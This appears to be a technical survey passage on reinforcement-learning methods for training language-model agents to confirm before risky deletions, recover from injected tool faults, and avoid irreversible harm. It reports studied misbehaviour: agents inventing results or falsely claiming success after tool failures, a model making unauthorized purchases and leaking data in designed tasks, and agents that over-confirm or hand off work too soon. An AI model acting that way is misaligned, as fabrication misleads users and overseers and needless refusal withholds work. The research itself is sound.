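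Most agents are in between, with some evidence about the path but no certainty. Suppose 90% of wrong paths and 5% of right paths contain a variable that the agent never set. In ordinary use, paths with this warning sign are wrong 15% of the time, and paths without it are wrong 0.1% of the time. With a 50-minute folder, the threshold c / L is 2%, so the agent should ask only when it sees the sign, which is on about 6% of deletions. If half the paths sampled for training are wrong, the odds that a path is wrong are multiplied by 99, with or without the sign. Paths without the sign are then wrong 9.5% of the time in training, which is above the threshold, so the agent learns to ask about every deletion.

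The agent may need to run a check to tell whether a path is right. For example, an agent that sees `$HOME` in a command has to print the variable to learn where it points. A trainer who drops the weights should therefore test the finished policy on deletions at their natural frequency and count how often it asks when the path is right.

In GRPO, the trainer has to apply the weight to the advantages rather than the rewards. All the rollouts in a group face the same path and have the same weight, so normalization would cancel a weight applied to their rewards.

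### Frequency without amounts

Oversampling makes wrong paths common enough to learn from, but comparisons still don't record how much better one option is than the other. If half the pairs have a wrong path, confirming wins half of them, and a reward model that can't distinguish wrong paths from correct ones scores the two options equally, whatever the folder is worth. Weighting the comparisons to correct for the oversampling only brings confirming's win rate back down to 1%.

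Without weights, the trainer effectively decides the result by choosing the sampling rate. Confirming wins overall if 60% of the paths are wrong, but loses if 40% are. Choosing a round number such as one half is therefore risky when the reward model can't distinguish the states.

A trainer who knows the stakes can account for them by sampling each kind of pair in proportion to its natural frequency times the number of minutes that separate the two rollouts. For the usual folder, wrong paths get 0.01 × 999 = 9.99 and right paths get 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so 91% of the pairs should have a wrong path, and confirming wins 91% of comparisons. For the 50-minute folder, the weights are 0.49 and 0.99, so confirming wins only 33%. The comparisons now favor the correct action for both folders. But the trainer had to supply the minutes, and could have used them directly as numerical rewards if the training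 method accepted them.

Normalized GRPO has the same limitation. When half the paths are wrong, a single confirming rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65, and these average to zero for an agent that can't tell right paths from wrong ones. Applying the weights brings the average back to −2.6. If the agent can tell the paths apart, the unweighted advantages train it to take the right action in each state.

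### Finding hard states

All of this assumes that the trainer can produce a wrong path on demand. Before language-model agents became common, researchers studied how to find rare failures in simulated robots, vehicles and computer networks. Those systems were far simpler than a coding agent's environment, but the main designs still apply to such agents.

The most direct design changes the environment's probabilities. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied it to computing jobs that move between servers to stay near a moving user, such as a connected car. A server fails 1% of the time. The agent can keep a backup on another server, which carries a small penalty at every step and helps only after a failure, so the backup has the same kind of payoff as a confirmation.

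Siew and colleagues used Q-learning, the method that deep Q-networks are based on. Their simulator first makes servers fail half the time, then adjusts the rate to match failures' share of the expected cost. Importance weights correct each update for the altered rate, and the researchers proved that the basic version, which stores a separate value for every state and action, converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. In a test with nine server locations, the learned value of one state was −15 with a backup on a different server, −75 with no backup, and −81 with the backup on the same server as the job. Ordinary Q-learning, trained with failures at their natural rate, ended with higher average costs. The neural network version had higher costs than ordinary Q-learning when nothing failed and much lower costs when something did.

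Their adaptive rate could let an agent forget a habit it has learned. While the agent never confirms, wrong paths cause all of its loss, so the rule would sample them as often as allowed. Once the agent always confirms, it loses the same minute on a wrong path as on a right one, and the rate would drift back toward 1%. Siew and colleagues set a minimum sampling rate, and a trainer would need one high enough to prevent the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues saw in their networks once disasters stopped.

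When the simulator has no setting for the failure, an algorithm can learn which disturbances cause it. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tests this on a simulated car that turns left across traffic and crashes 1.7 times in a million runs. Plain sampling needs about 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The researchers trained the other car to cause crashes until 75% of runs ended in one, then weighted the results to estimate the natural crash probability. The estimate settled after about 1,000 runs, but its spread over five repetitions was larger than the probability itself. A rival method caused crashes even more often but estimated their natural probability as near zero, probably because it kept finding the same few kinds of crash.

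Corso and colleagues saw this more clearly with a simulated pendulum that a controller balances against random pushes. It falls about twice in 100,000 runs, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. When pushes could have any strength, a single learned sampling distribution tended to find only one side, and its estimates were off by 51%. With two distributions, each specialized in one side, and the error fell to 10%. A search for wrong paths could fail in the same way. If it finds only unset variables, the agent will learn to check variables but will still delete the wrong one of two folders with the same name. Early trials of the method also failed when there were many actions to control at once, which suggests it may not work well if applied directly to language.

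Older versions of a policy can also help find hard states, because they fail more often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used less robust agents to learn which situations cause failures. They then tested the final agent mostly in those situations and adjusted the measured failure rate to account for this. For a simulated humanoid and car, this found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. The method only picks the starting conditions of a run, so it can't intervene halfway through. It also works best if the final agent fails in the same kinds of situations as its predecessors, which is plausible for a policy that has only learned to confirm more often.

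*Dream2Discern* (2026) describes a failure predictor for teams of language-model agents. The predictor trains on unfinished runs. At each length, half of these runs went on to succeed and half to fail, so the predictor can't just learn that long runs tend to fail. A trainer could use such a predictor to choose which runs to resample.

The largest published reductions in the number of test runs needed come from road testing. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to make dangerous maneuvers at selected moments and otherwise drive normally. On a two-lane highway, their test car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs with natural traffic and once in 310 runs with the trained traffic. After the results were weighted to correct for the added danger, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the crash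 rate to a set precision took 190 million runs with natural traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles.

Training the traffic was itself a rare-event problem, because its actions almost never led to a crash. Feng and colleagues solved it by discarding every step at which no crash was close, which removed 99.3% of the steps in one experiment. An otherwise identical learner that trained on every step made no progress.

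A coding agent's run also contains hundreds of steps that have nothing to do with the one deletion that matters, so discarding steps is attractive here too. However, the discarded driving steps don't affect the crash rate, while each deletion with a right path is a case where confirming wastes a minute. If a trainer discards these safe deletions, training no longer accounts for the wasted time, and the agent will learn to ask every time.

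### Restarting from the policy's own failures

A language-model agent often creates its own hard states. For example, a path may be wrong because of something the agent did twenty commands earlier, which no simulator setting controls. But once this has happened, the trainer has a record of the steps that led to it and can start new rollouts from partway through that record. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) gives the reason for doing so, which is that reinforcement learning teaches a policy how to act in a state only through the continuations sampled from that state.

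*MiRL* (2026) does this for agents that work in a terminal. It takes recorded runs in which the policy misbehaved, cuts each one at the misbehavior, and starts a whole GRPO group from that point. If training always began at step zero, it would take a lot of computation for the same misbehavior to recur by chance in long and variable runs.

Where the trainer cuts the run matters. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses questions that a model already answers correctly nearly every time. It takes one of the rare wrong answers, cuts it at every 10% of its length from 10% to 90%, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer from each cut. The success rate tends to fall from near 100% toward 0% as the cut moves later, because the mistake has taken hold more firmly. Starting from a cut somewhere in the middle, where the model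 sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, largely solves the problem of silent groups. At a 50% success rate, more than 99% of groups of 8 contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 15% at a 98% success rate.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, built a full training method around restarts. They were trying to fix a habit of small models, which respond to an error from a tool by repeating the same invalid call. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, eventually succeeded in only about 20% of the tasks in which it had met an error. Their method has three stages:

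1. The policy attempts each task 8 times, and an ordinary GRPO update follows. The reward covers the format of the tool call, the choice of tool and its arguments, and the length of the response.
2. Software flags every attempt that has an invalid format or falls short of fully correct. It appends an error message to the conversation, after the failed call. For format errors this is a standard message. For other errors, a second model compares the failed call with the correct one and writes a sentence or two in the style of a real system's response.
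3. The policy continues several times from this extended conversation. GRPO compares these recovery attempts with one another and updates the policy again. The newest failures come first, so that the policy practices on mistakes it still makes.

The extra update in the third stage trains only what the policy does after the error. Because it compares recovery attempts only with one another, it does not reward the policy for making the error. The method uses no importance weights, although errors are far more common in these restarts than in ordinary use. Omitting them seems safe because the error message appears in the conversation, so the policy can detect that it is in a hard state.

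Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by calling tools over several turns and can retry after errors. To see how much the wording of the error messages mattered, they also tried restarts in which every error produced the same generic one. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Restarts, generic message | Restarts, simulated diagnostic |
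|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.1 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | 36.4 | 37.3 | 40.9 |
| 8 billion | 42.8 | 44.0 | 46.8 |

The largest model's rate of success after an error rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and its rate of success without any error rose by 1.75, so practicing recovery didn't make it more careless. Extra training doesn't fully explain the gain, because when both methods had 432 updates, ordinary GRPO scored 41.8% and the restarts scored 46.8%. Results were more mixed on the customer-service tasks of another benchmark, TAU2-Bench, where a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation did better in two of three areas.

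Restarting alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. Most of it depends on messages from a model that has seen the correct answer. Human annotators judged that 96% of a sample of these messages didn't give the answer away, but the standard was lenient. One message that Zhang and colleagues present as acceptable gives the agent the value a parameter requires.

In one example, the model trained with restarts also learned to check. A log file had moved to another folder, and this model searched for the file before reading it. The model trained with ordinary GRPO guessed at the file's location and then invented an option for the command that lists files.

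Training an agent not to delete the wrong folder is harder this way, because the command runs without an error. The trainer has to find the mistake by comparing the disk before and after, then restart from just before the deletion, because little can be recovered afterward. If the agent confirms only 2% of the time, most groups started there will still be silent. But each rollout is now only a few steps long, so the trainer can use larger groups, and with 64 rollouts per group, 73% of groups are mixed. The trainer also needs restarts from just before correct deletions, or the agent will learn to ask for confirmation after every restart.

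### New tasks from observed failures

Restarts train the agent on the exact situation in which it failed. Another option is to write new tasks that call for the same skill. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated shop assistant that handles cancellations, exchanges and returns.

In this system, one language model periodically reads a sample of the agent's failed and successful runs and looks for recurring mistakes. A second model then writes up to ten new tasks aimed at those mistakes. For each task, it starts with a sequence of tool calls that has already worked in the simulated shop and writes a customer request that those calls would fulfil, so every new task has a known solution. If the agent keeps choosing the wrong version of a product, for example, the new requests involve several products with similar names. The new tasks are added to the old ones in training,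 and the next batch is based on the agent's subsequent failures.

Early in training, the system mostly found steps the agent had skipped, such as calculating a price difference. Later it found subtler failures, including cases where the agent identified the right action but didn't ask for the confirmation that the shop's rules required. It then generated tasks in which the customer's reply to a confirmation request needed clarification. The list of mistakes it looks for includes asking for too many confirmations and refusing unnecessarily, so it can also correct excessive caution.

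Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on the retail part of TAU2-Bench. It completed 66.4% of tasks before training, 69.0% after training on general tasks, and 74.9% after training on the targeted ones. The chance of succeeding three times in a row on the same task rose from 43.2% to 51.2%. The gap between general and targeted training was larger for a model that had first learned from example conversations. That model started at 74.3% and ended at 68.1% with general tasks or 78.1% with targeted ones. These are overall success rates, so they don't show how much the agent improved at asking for confirmation.

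The system can work only with failures that the reward has already registered. It looked for patterns after every 192 tasks (12 batches of 16). If one task in 100 has a wrong path, about two will turn up in that many tasks, but if only one in 10,000 does, the chance of seeing any is about 2%. Mistakes involving a folder that the reward function never checks would not appear among the failures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare scenarios and suggest adding some designed by hand.

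### Missing states, large weights and failed restores

Importance sampling has the same limitation. The weighted average is correct only if q gives some probability to every state that contributes to the loss. If the agent has never worked on a machine with two folders of the same name, the data contains no such cases to reweight, so the trainer has to build them.

Reaching the state may not be enough either, because if every continuation fails, the group provides no training signal. *Where RL Breaks* proposes finding phrases that tend to appear in failed attempts, retrieving related passages from the model's pretraining data, training the model on them, and then repeating the reinforcement learning.

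Large weights cause a different problem. They arise when training rarely samples something that is common in ordinary use. Suppose a trainer makes 99.9% of paths wrong. A right path then turns up once in 1,000 samples, with a weight of 990. The minutes wasted on confirming right paths still average 0.99 per deletion, but the variance of that estimate is about 980, compared with 0.98 when half the paths are wrong. Most updates would leave out the wasted time, and an occasional one would greatly exaggerate it. This is why Siew and colleagues limit their sampling rate at both ends.

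In long runs, the problem can appear even with moderate changes. If a trainer alters the probability of each action, a run's weight is the product of the ratios of original to altered probability at every step, as Corso and colleagues show. If the altered policy was half as likely as the original to take the action it took at each of 20 steps, the weight is about a million. Restarts avoid this because trainers normally use them without weights, but then the agent has to recognize the hard state from what it can see.

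Restarts are also difficult in practice because the computer has to be put back as it was. The text of a run is easy to save, but the agent also needs the files and running programs as they were at that moment. *MiRL* doesn't save a copy of the machine at every step because that would take too much storage, and it discards any recorded run whose state it can't reach again. This may remove some of the most useful cases, since runs with actions that nobody can undo are also hard to restore.

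Rerunning the recorded commands isn't always safe. *Belayer* (2026), a system for resuming agent training after a crash, points out that many actions have a further effect if repeated, such as delivering a second email. The system restores the files, running programs and the agent's conversation from the same saved moment, and uses a sandbox to keep the agent from changing anything outside it. This works for a folder in a container but not for a customer's live database.

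Saving the machine's state less often reduces storage. *Returning to Development States* (2026) copies the whole machine only at promising points, such as after the agent has edited files or run tests. For training an agent to confirm, the natural point to save is just before any command that deletes or overwrites something. Ordinary software can often detect these commands.

*Returning to Development States* uses its copies of the machine to give an agent further attempts at a task, not to train it, and each attempt starts with the restored machine and an empty conversation. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) similarly keeps the code edits from a failing run but discards the text, because written summaries tended to lock the new attempt into the old line of reasoning. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the conversation and the machine, and adds a note on what the abandoned attempt learned.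 For training, the choice between these methods depends on the behavior being taught. An agent learning to recover from its own error needs to see the conversation in which it made the error. An agent that starts with an empty conversation on a machine with half-finished work instead practices inspecting files it doesn't remember changing before it deletes any.

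## Injecting tool failures to train error recovery

A trainer who restarts an agent from its own failures has to wait for it to fail. Tools also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as when a server times out, a password expires, or a database returns last week's prices. A trainer can produce these failures at will by placing software between the agent and its tools that replaces some of the tools' replies. This gives the agent practice at recovering, which demonstrations of good work rarely provide.

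### Why good demonstrations teach little about recovery

Developers often begin by training an agent to imitate a person or a stronger model, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so they seldom show how to recover from one. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) explained why this lack of examples matters more as tasks get longer.

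Suppose an agent trained on demonstrations chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations a demonstrator would reach. One wrong action can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to go wrong again. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can therefore grow with T²ε instead of Tε. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 50 steps, an agent that gets back on track after each mistake makes 0.5 mistakes on average, while one whose first mistake spoils every later step makes 10.9. At 100 steps, the averages are 1 and 37.

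Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two video games. In a kart race, they trained a program to steer by imitating a human driver. Training on more laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle, but the learner sometimes got stuck right against one.

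Their solution, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and records the situations it gets into. An expert then supplies the right action for each, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The researchers also proved that the extra loss is at most u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterward. When recovery takes only a few steps, u stays small and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task.

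Several methods for language-model agents follow the same idea. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a stronger model takes over at a random turn without being told that another model wrote the earlier steps. *ReTerm* (2026) starts the stronger model from saved failures in a terminal and keeps about 10,000 of the resulting recoveries for training. On software tasks, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports better results from mixing the two models' actions than from plain imitation or GRPO. Failed expert runs, which trainers normally throw away, can also contain recoveries. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) found some in which the expert had backed out of a harmful action before failing for another reason.

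*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether extra training of any kind could explain such gains, using agents that operate a computer. It trained one copy of a model on 8,577 recoveries and another on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. On situations taken from the model's own failures, the recovery score rose from 19.9% to 23.6% with successful runs and to 35.2% with recoveries. The copy trained on recoveries also did better when nothing was wrong at the start, solving 24.5% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 13.8%.

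### The injection procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the ways the tools can fail, including ways that produce no error message.
2. Replace some of the tools' replies with these faults during training.
3. Decide before each episode whether the agent can still complete the task, and by what route.
4. Reward completion, with a small deduction for wasted steps.
5. Run some rollouts without faults, so that the agent keeps its ordinary skills.

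Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, injected nine kinds of tool fault into simulated customer service at an online shop. For six of them, the simulator does not carry out the call and produces a visible error: a timeout, a rate limit, a server error, a refused login, a garbled reply or a changed data format. The other three are silent, meaning the call goes through but the reply has missing fields, outdated values or numbers that are wrong by 10–25%.

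Each call to a working tool has a 60% chance of a clean reply, a 26% chance of a visible error and a 14% chance of a silent one. At those rates, only 0.6% of runs would get through ten calls without a fault. Chen and colleagues intended this as a severe test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail.

They also assigned each training episode to one of three scenarios:

| Scenario | What the simulator does | What the agent should do | Share of episodes in the last phase |
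|---|---|---|---|
| A retry works | Blocks no tool permanently | Try again | 30% |
| A switch is needed | Blocks one of several equivalent routes for the whole episode | Use another route | 45% |
| Nothing works | Blocks every route for the whole episode | Stop and pass the problem to a person | 25% |

For example, if the tool that looks up a product by its number is down, the agent can search by name. Training began with only the first scenario and introduced the others in stages.

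### Why random faults reward luck

Without the third step, every call would have a 40% chance of failing. An agent that ignored error messages and tried each call up to five times would get a clean reply 99% of the time. It would look robust in training, but its retries wouldn't help in an outage that lasted all day.

Random faults also make it harder to assign credit. Suppose all eight rollouts in a GRPO group hit a fault on the same call, and each retries once before giving up. Each has a 60% chance of success. In 98% of such groups, some rollouts succeed and others fail, so training encourages the successful ones and discourages the rest, although they all did the same thing. Training can also discourage a sensible switch to another tool because the second tool happened to time out. These errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning.

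If the trainer sets the scenario in advance, retrying cannot succeed by luck when the agent should switch tools. The tools that remain open still fail at random, but never more than twice in a row, so the third attempt always works. An agent that still gets an error on the third attempt has good evidence that the tool is closed.

Mixing in clean episodes brings back some of the noise. Chen and colleagues ran each task 16 times, eight without faults and eight with them, and compared all 16 rewards together. A rollout could therefore fall below the average just because its tools failed. The added noise doesn't favor any particular action, since the agent did not choose the faults, but comparing rewards only within each half would probably give a steadier signal.

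### The reward for finishing

The reward in *Bench2Robust* depends on whether the agent completed the task:

R = efficiency × repetition, if the task is complete

R = 0.3 × (required actions done / required actions) × repetition, otherwise

Efficiency is 1 for the first 12 turns, then falls by 0.02 per turn to a minimum of 0.3. Repetition is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 when the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 at four. An agent that finishes in 20 turns without repeating itself gets 0.84, and one that does half the required actions and fails gets 0.15. A few extra turns of recovery therefore lower the score far less than failing the task does.

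The repetition rule suits the faults less well. About one call in six faults twice in a row. The third identical call is then certain to work, but it halves the reward. The resulting 0.5 is still more than the agent can get by failing.

Partial credit is meant to prevent silent groups, which 38% of the training tasks would otherwise produce. Even with partial credit, the policy collapsed into repeating itself within 25 to 30 iterations unless the researchers limited how far it could move from the original model.

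The untrained model rarely recovered from tool failures, so its rollouts contained few successes to reinforce. Chen and colleagues therefore added text they call Bayesian Tool Memory to the prompt. For each tool and type of error, it gives the share of past episodes that succeeded despite the error. It also lists alternative tools and includes rules, such as retrying at least once and handing over to a person only after trying the alternatives.

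### What training and memory each added

Before training anything, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, with and without tool faults. Faults lowered the completion rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points. In the remaining one, it rose by 6 points, which is within the noise for a set of only 50 tasks. The rate fell for strong models too. GLM-4.7 completed 89.5% of telecom tasks with working tools and 68.4% with faults.

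They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 937 shop tasks and tested it on 402 others. The table gives the percentage completed. In the last column, the agent had five extra tools that gave it other ways to get the same information.

| Version | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Training only | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
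| Runtime memory only | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Training alone added 6.3 points with the original tools, and the memory alone added 16.8. Combining the two added another 3.9 points. None of this noticeably hurt performance when the tools worked.

Much of the memory's benefit came from its written rules and list of alternatives. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, these raised completion from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the statistics alone raised it to 24.9%. The researchers also updated the memory in the table after each test episode with the benchmark's success-or-failure result, an advantage that a deployed agent may lack.

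A page of advice is therefore the cheaper place to start for a developer who controls the prompt. Training is more useful for faults that the advice handles badly. When replies contained wrong numbers, the advice reduced completion by 4.6 points, but adding training raised it by 10.5. Each model was trained only once, so a repeat could give a different gain. Standard supervised fine-tuning and standard GRPO left performance under faults within a point of the original model's when the agent had only the original tools, and about 2 points below it with the extra tools.

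### No reward for stopping

When nothing works, the task is impossible and the agent can earn only partial credit. Chen and colleagues considered rewarding the agent for stopping correctly but decided against it, because it might teach the agent to give up too soon.

If stopping in an impossible episode earned a reward of 1, the same as completing a possible one, the agent could learn to quit at the first error. With a quarter of the episodes impossible, quitting that way would average 0.25. Early in training, an agent that kept trying, completed a fifth of the possible episodes and had not yet learned to stop would average about 0.15, leaving partial credit aside. The original model was already prone to quitting early. In one of the paper's examples, it transferred a customer to a human agent after a single garbled reply, though it had another way to look the customer up.

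But without such a reward term, the reward doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways to fail. The agent can tell the customer that the system is down, falsely claim that the exchange went through, or keep making varied but useless calls. All three earn the same reward if the agent has completed the same number of required actions. The reward penalizes only repeated identical calls. Any instruction to stop comes from the rules in the prompt, which are absent when a developer uses the trained model without the memory.

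After impossible episodes were added to training, the agent handed over to a person in 33.3% of episodes, up from 23.7%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that the agent had learned when to stop, since they didn't measure whether the handovers were right. They also left impossible episodes out of the final test because the benchmark gives no credit for them. The trainer knows in advance which episodes are impossible, so a bonus for handing over could be limited to those. This option is discussed later, under keeping the behavior to the cases that call for it.

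Agents often handle tool failures badly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with injected faults. Depending on the agent, 19–68% of runs recovered correctly and 6–26% ended with a made-up answer presented as fact. The agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused outright. Incomplete data led to fabrication more often, in up to 38% of runs. A bonus for stopping when every tool is blocked would therefore miss many of the worst cases, in which the agent doesn't notice that a reply is incomplete.

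### Training on examples of recovery

A trainer can also teach stopping by demonstration, with no reward to tune. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) built more than 50,000 examples of agents dealing with tool errors. They injected failures into recorded runs, cut each run at the failure, and had GPT-5 write a suitable continuation. They then trained the model to imitate these examples, with extra weight on the text that described the recovery. In some cases, the recommended response is to stop. For example, when a service rejects the agent's permissions, the agent should report this and not retry. After a server error, it should retry with growing pauses, then report the problem if three or four attempts fail.

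With PALADIN, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 recovered from 89.7% of failures, up from 23.8%. A version trained only on successful runs recovered from 32.8%. PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures while it works, and without this lookup Gemma's recovery rate falls to 61.4%. As in *Bench2Robust*, much of the benefit therefore depends on help at runtime, although training has a larger effect here.

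The high scores call for some caution because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, following guidelines that specified the expected recovery. The trained model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly. Vuddanti and colleagues also report success on errors that were not among the stored examples, but the recovery rates for those errors match the rates in their main test for all four models, so these results add little separate evidence.

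Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, focused instead on failures caused by the agent's own incorrect calls. They broke correct calls in four ways: making them out of order, repeating them needlessly, choosing the wrong tool or corrupting the arguments. A language model wrote the resulting error message, and the agent then had to write a short diagnosis and a corrected call. They used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for a diagnosis similar to the reference and a call that matched the reference exactly.

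The researchers compared this with simpler approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The table gives the percentage of broken calls the model repaired.

| Method | One attempt | At least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Prompt asking for reflection | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.2 | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 26.4 |

Reinforcement learning did best, but the agent still failed more than 95% of its first attempts. Three models gained between 2 and 4.5 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL v3, an earlier version of the tool-calling benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used.

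This training discourages stopping more strongly than *Bench2Robust* does. Every reference answer contains at least one tool call, and the agent gets a lower reward if it makes none. This works for errors the agent can fix, such as a misspelled argument. If the training also included failures that no call could fix, the same reward would teach the agent to keep calling tools. PALADIN's examples are more useful for teaching when to stop, while reinforcement learning gives the agent more practice at repairing its own calls.

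### How the agent receives the error

An agent that can recover from an error may still fail to do so if the error is presented in an unhelpful form. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open models without training them. It compared leaving the error in the tool's reply, where it normally appears, with restating it as a note in the user's turn. Some notes included a sentence of guidance, such as that the failure was temporary and the same call should work. Some versions also deleted the failed call from the conversation.

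In the first experiment, when a tool's reply contained a temporary error, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When a note replaced the failed call, the same five almost always chose correctly. The models were partly following instructions, since the note included guidance on what to do. But the note's position also affected the choices of four models, even when the guidance was the same.

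Deleting the failed call also made Llama models keep trying when they could not fix the error. Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, but in only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. With the failed call kept and the note in a new user turn after it, the model stopped correctly in 100% of cases. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note that replaced the call did not help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

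Woo and colleagues then built software that detects errors and adds the note in a new turn. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool failures, the software raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models of 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models of 32–70 billion. It had no measurable effect on the Loud/Quiet benchmark. Its rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A version that was always given the correct fault type scored 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its guidance in the tool's reply. This suggests that accurate information about the fault matters more than where the agent reads it.

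The note also prevented some fabrication. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the software on, but with it off, two models wrote a results file anyway in 33% and 50% of their runs, and they must have invented the contents.

These results make the effect of training harder to measure. If every injected fault has the same format, the agent may learn to respond to that format and do worse when another program reports errors differently. A trainer can vary the format and then test the agent in the software that will run it. Comparing the trained agent with an untrained one that gets a clear note would also show whether the training was worth the expense.

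### Other domains and other faults

Recovery habits carry over only weakly to new kinds of work. Chen and colleagues tested their shop-trained model, without the memory, on tasks from other areas. Task completion under faults rose by 2.7 points on airline customer service and 1.5 points on BFCL, compared with 6.3 on new shop tasks. The change on telecom tasks was within the noise. Adding a memory written for the new area brought the gains over the original model to 9.0 points on airline tasks and 5.0 on BFCL. The agent seems to learn some general persistence, but it still needs to know which tools can replace which.

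Recovery skills may carry over less well between types of fault than within one type. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors within single runs, where the agent had already recovered from the earlier error. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. This evidence is indirect, because the agents were not trained between the two errors and some types may be easier to recover from. It still favors injecting many types of fault over repeating a few.

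The gains persist when faults are less common. With 95% of replies fault-free instead of 60%, training and memory together raised completion on the shop tasks from 53.2% to 62.2%.

The injected faults also leave out a kind of real failure that can make retrying dangerous. In *Bench2Robust*, a call that returns a visible error has never taken effect, so repeating it is always safe. But a real payment service can charge a customer and then time out before confirming, and an agent that has learned to retry after every timeout would charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues give a similar warning about their own guidance and recommend restricting it to calls that are safe to repeat. A trainer can add this case by letting some calls take effect before returning an error and counting a duplicate charge as a loss. The agent should then check whether the payment went through before trying again.

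## Constructing scenarios in which an irreversible action does harm

An agent that checks whether a payment went through before retrying it has learned to be careful with one irreversible action after a tool fails. But many accidents happen when every tool works correctly and the agent uses one to delete the wrong folder or email the wrong customer. Ordinary training rarely penalizes these mistakes, because the agent runs in a disposable container that usually holds nothing of value beyond the project.

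A trainer can make such mistakes affect training by putting something valuable within the agent's reach, giving the agent a reason to touch it, and checking afterward whether it is still there. This is a constructed scenario, a training task that makes a hard state certain or likely. Mistakes are far more common in such tasks than in ordinary work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged for serious misbehavior on about one in 740 replayed tasks from employees' everyday coding. In workplace tasks that OpenAI designed to invite mistakes, almost one in five runs ended in a mistake such as an unauthorized purchase or a leak of private data.

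### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible for an agent if the agent can't restore the earlier situation afterward. Typical examples are deleting data that has no backup, sending a message and spending money. Many cases are a matter of degree. A shop may refund a purchase after a week, and a second email can correct the first but can't make anyone forget it. Reversibility also depends on who is acting, since an administrator may be able to restore a database from a backup that the agent can't reach.

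Earlier research measured reversibility in small simulated worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, started from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. In the simplest case, if the shortest route from state x to state y takes n steps, the reachability R(x, y) is γ^n, where γ is a number no greater than 1. If there is no route, R is 0. The penalty for side effects is then

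penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

The penalty measures how much the agent has made unreachable compared with a baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The trainer subtracts a multiple of this penalty from the reward.

Suppose a computer has two folders, which the agent can delete but not restore. There are four states, depending on which folders exist, and with γ = 1 all four are fully reachable at the start. Deleting one folder leaves two states reachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Deleting both leaves one, for a total penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the start, would reach its maximum after the first deletion, so it would give the agent no further reason to spare the second folder.

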